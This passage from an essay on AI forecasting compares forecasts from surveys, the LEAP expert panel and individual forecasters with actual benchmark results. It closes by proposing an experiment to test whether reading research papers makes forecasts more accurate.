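| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench, which METR built, sets the starting code at 0 and a strong human solution at 1.

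This record is impressive, especially compared with the 2022 tournament. The respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. When they gave 80 percent intervals, the outcome fell within them 70 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The respondents' overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but it overstates their accuracy, partly because it combines answers given before and after OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly 30 points too low, and o3 passed it a year early. The median of the later answers was about 10 points too high.

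The early respondents are more useful for judging research as a signal. OpenAI had reported in September that scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. This was a reason to expect a large jump on a mathematics test with checkable answers, but the typical early respondent did not expect one. A single new score then changed people's forecasts far more than the description of the method had.

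Only some respondents gave reasons, a few dozen for Cybench, so Epoch AI's reading of them is suggestive at best. On RE-Bench, people who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that the tasks suited reasoning models, gave fast feedback and would attract a lot of developer effort. Those who forecast below 0.9 offered little more than a guess. The people in between relied more on past rates of improvement, and the outcome of 1.13 fell in their range. The outcome might have been higher if METR had tested other leading models, which would have favored the high forecasters, who reasoned about methods.

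Forecasts on SWE-bench Verified were seven points too high, even though they also came with arguments about reasoning models that Epoch AI thought were broadly right. Some respondents pointed out that programming suited such models, that companies were competing on this benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had not risen further.

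On Cybench, respondents discussed how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Some also expected companies to withhold results that would make their models look dangerous. The survey's organizers told respondents that the record was 35 percent, not knowing that a US government institute had measured o1 at 45 percent. Respondents predicted a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45 percent would have given a forecast of 72 percent and halved their error.

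General optimism about AI made little difference to forecasters' scores. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to make higher forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups scored about the same. Those who expected them later did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance.

The survey did not include a trend fit, but Pimpale and colleagues published one for SWE-bench Verified in February 2025. It projected a score of 87 percent for the best frameworks in January 2026. The survey's median forecast was 88 percent, and the actual score was 80.9 percent. The median forecast of hundreds of people, some of whom were thinking hard about reasoning models, was therefore within a point of a curve fitted only to past scores and dates.

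### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to a fair test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, together with superforecasters and members of the public. Participants see in advance the rule for deciding each question, along with past values where these exist. They write down their reasons and earn rewards based on a proper scoring rule. LEAP still doesn't include a trend fit as a competitor or measure which participants follow the research.

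About 30 percent of the experts on this panel are computer scientists, 35 percent work on policy, 20 percent are economists and 15 percent come from industry. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of any of these groups. If knowing how models learn to reason led to different forecasts, we would expect the computer scientists to differ from the economists. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts expected slightly more progress.

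Both have mostly been too low on benchmarks. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to reach 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, but it passed 90 percent in 2026. In late 2025 the median expert forecast 14 percent for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. That miss was smaller than it looks because, as a reader of the post pointed out, the test had only 15 such problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the forecast was equivalent to about two.

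The panel's thinking is clearer in its forecasts of METR's time horizon. In April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, participants forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the average pace between 2019 and 2025. At the faster 2025 pace of a doubling every 135 days, the figure would have been 5.6 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

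Both groups gave almost exactly the answer that a fit to the old trend would have given. Knowing about reasoning models might have led them to use the newer trend, but it does not seem to have helped the experts more than the superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected the same measure to reach eight hours in 2028 and the median expert in 2030, while even the seven-month trend reaches that level in 2027.

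Forecasts by people who write AI papers can be even less accurate. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

### Forecasters who named the methods

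Benjamin Todd is the clearest example of someone who followed the research closely and wrote down what he expected from it. In March 2025 he argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent frameworks would all keep driving progress until 2028, and so far they have.

Todd's forecasts were much too low. He joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast there that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for errors like this. He was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can grow under steady progress, because he was thinking in percentage points added, when going from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20.

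Both are mistakes in reading trends. Todd reports that he had corrected them by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterward. He predicted an 80 percent time horizon of 6 hours at the end of 2026, close to what the 2025 pace implies, when most people expected about 3.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, entered her predictions in the AI 2025 survey on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. She finished third of the 421 participants. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her forecast within days. Her third place despite these errors suggests that most other participants missed by more.

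Cotra forecast an ECI record of 169 for the end of 2026. The record at the time was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast was almost exactly a trend fit. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. She also expected the longest 50 percent time horizon to grow from just under five hours to 24 hours, doubling about every five months, a pace between the historical one and that of 2025. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this forecast already looked too cautious by early March. In August she reviewed ten less formal milestones and thought they were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while organizing events and making videos were roughly on schedule.

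The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. It was largely correct in predicting that coding agents would begin to work more like employees than assistants, and that agents would be impressive but unreliable. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project found most of its qualitative predictions on schedule but estimated measured progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, though nearly half of those concern computing power. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. The project was grading its own work, but it published the details.

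Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had an earlier success with "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about the next five years that he published in August 2021. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had predicted that in 2025 developers would lose interest in making models bigger and turn to "making them run longer in bureaucracies of various designs before giving answers". These bureaucracies were groups of copies of a model that called on one another and checked each other's work, much like today's agent frameworks. He had also described models writing "notes to self", which we would now call a chain of thought.

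The papers that would later count as signals came out after Kokotajlo made his predictions. The first one on learned verifiers appeared two months later, the one on scratchpads three months later and STaR seven months later. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had looked at what language models could already do and asked what the obvious next step would be, and that he had been rather lucky with the years. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. He also expected the chip shortage to ease and AI propaganda to split the internet, and neither happened as he described.

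This essay is some evidence against the idea that a good forecaster needs to read the papers. Someone with a feel for the technology predicted the general shape of the 2024 break before the research that would signal it was published. But many people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, and people return to this essay because its predictions turned out well.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, is less open to that objection because it publishes about ten predictions a year and grades all of them. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. A separate breakdown of the 2018 to 2024 reports lists nine hits, two partial hits and five misses among 16 predictions about research. Counting each partial hit as half a hit, the success rate was 63 percent for research and 59 percent for all 59 predictions in those years,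 but a four-point difference means nothing with only 16 cases.

The people behind the report follow research for a living, so they are perhaps the closest to real research followers in any of these records. Their results are hard to score because a hit rate doesn't measure how confident they were, and they both choose which events to predict and grade their own predictions. There is also no trend fit to compare their predictions with. They have noticed that their misses are more often about timing than direction, as we would expect when the lags between papers and scores vary so widely.

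### Knowledge, optimism, trend reading or luck

A research follower who forecasts well may know the methods, be hopeful about AI in general, read trends better than other people, or be lucky.

Knowledge of methods seems to help people predict what kind of progress is coming. Todd correctly identified what would drive progress, and the AI 2027 team described coding agents well. But there is little evidence that this knowledge made numerical forecasts more accurate. Early respondents to the AI 2025 survey were unprepared for o3 despite the news of o1's training, and forecasters who understood reasoning models made forecasts for SWE-bench Verified that were too high.

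Optimism would explain the 2022 tournament results rather well, since the experts were also too hopeful about hydrogen. But whether optimism helps depends on what everyone else expects. In 2022 the typical forecast was far too low, so an optimist would have done better on nearly every AI question. The AI 2025 respondents were already optimistic as a group, and the more optimistic among them did no better. Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic but more accurate than most, which is hard to interpret because they know about unpublished methods and also have products to sell.

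Trend reading explains more of the details. Todd's errors and their correction were about trends, as was part of the Cybench miss, and the LEAP panel's time horizon forecast looks like a sound calculation with an outdated slope. But when two slopes are plausible, the scores alone may not give a forecaster a reason to prefer one for a year or more. Research may be most useful for making that choice. Whether reinforcement learning had further to go was a question about methods, and with a good answer in early 2025, Todd would have known not to settle on a forecast between the two trends.

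Luck is hard to rule out for any individual forecaster. If each of the 421 respondents had an even, independent chance of beating the median forecast on each of five benchmarks, about 13 would beat it on all five without any skill. Kokotajlo's essay and Todd's list of drivers are single documents by people we notice partly because they did well.

### An experiment with and without the papers

To separate these explanations, organizers could randomly assign people to four groups, give every group the same questions, and vary only what else each group receives.

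| Group | Past scores | Fitted trends | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Yes | No | None |
| Trends | Yes | Yes | None |
| Relevant research | Yes | Yes | Papers that report gains on this benchmark or a similar one |
| Unrelated research | Yes | Yes | Equally promising papers about other kinds of task |

If the trends group beats the scores-only group, help with reading trends improves forecasts. Reading about repeated successes might make anyone more optimistic, and the unrelated papers control for that effect. If knowledge of methods helps, people given relevant papers should forecast better than those given unrelated ones, with the largest advantage on benchmarks that the methods suit. Some questions should concern things that tend to change slowly, so that raising every forecast reduces accuracy. Repeating the experiment with the same people would help distinguish skill from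 luck, because lucky forecasters should fall back toward the average.

To include false alarms, the organizers would have to choose the papers by a rule set in advance, such as taking every paper from the past three years that reports a gain above a certain size.

AI forecasters may be better subjects for this comparison than people, who can't forget papers they have read. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on its benchmark of general questions. An organizer can run identical copies of one system, cut off from the internet, and give papers to only some of them. An organizer could also test older models on past breaks. A model whose training data ended in late 2023 has no information about o1, so it could forecast 2024 scores with and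 without the papers published that spring. It would be a weaker forecaster than today's systems, and skill on general questions may not carry over to this task. Wu and colleagues found that models did no better than chance at predicting whether a given scientific advance would happen.

The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. Suppose, as an invented example, that relevant papers add 0.3 to the average log score, and that the advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1. An experiment would need about 87 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. Benchmarks are far from independent, because one new model can raise the scores on all of them. If the advantages on k questions have a correlation of ρ with one another, the questions are worth only

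k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two, so the experiment would need some 46 rounds. At one round every three months, that is more than eleven years. Running many copies of an AI forecaster reduces the noise within each round but doesn't create more breaks to forecast.

LEAP could begin on a smaller scale with its existing panel. Murphy and colleagues plan to run the panel for at least three years and to repeat earlier questions from the second year, which will show whether the same people stay ahead. They would need to add a published trend fit for each benchmark question, made before the answers come in, and a short question about which recent papers participants have read.
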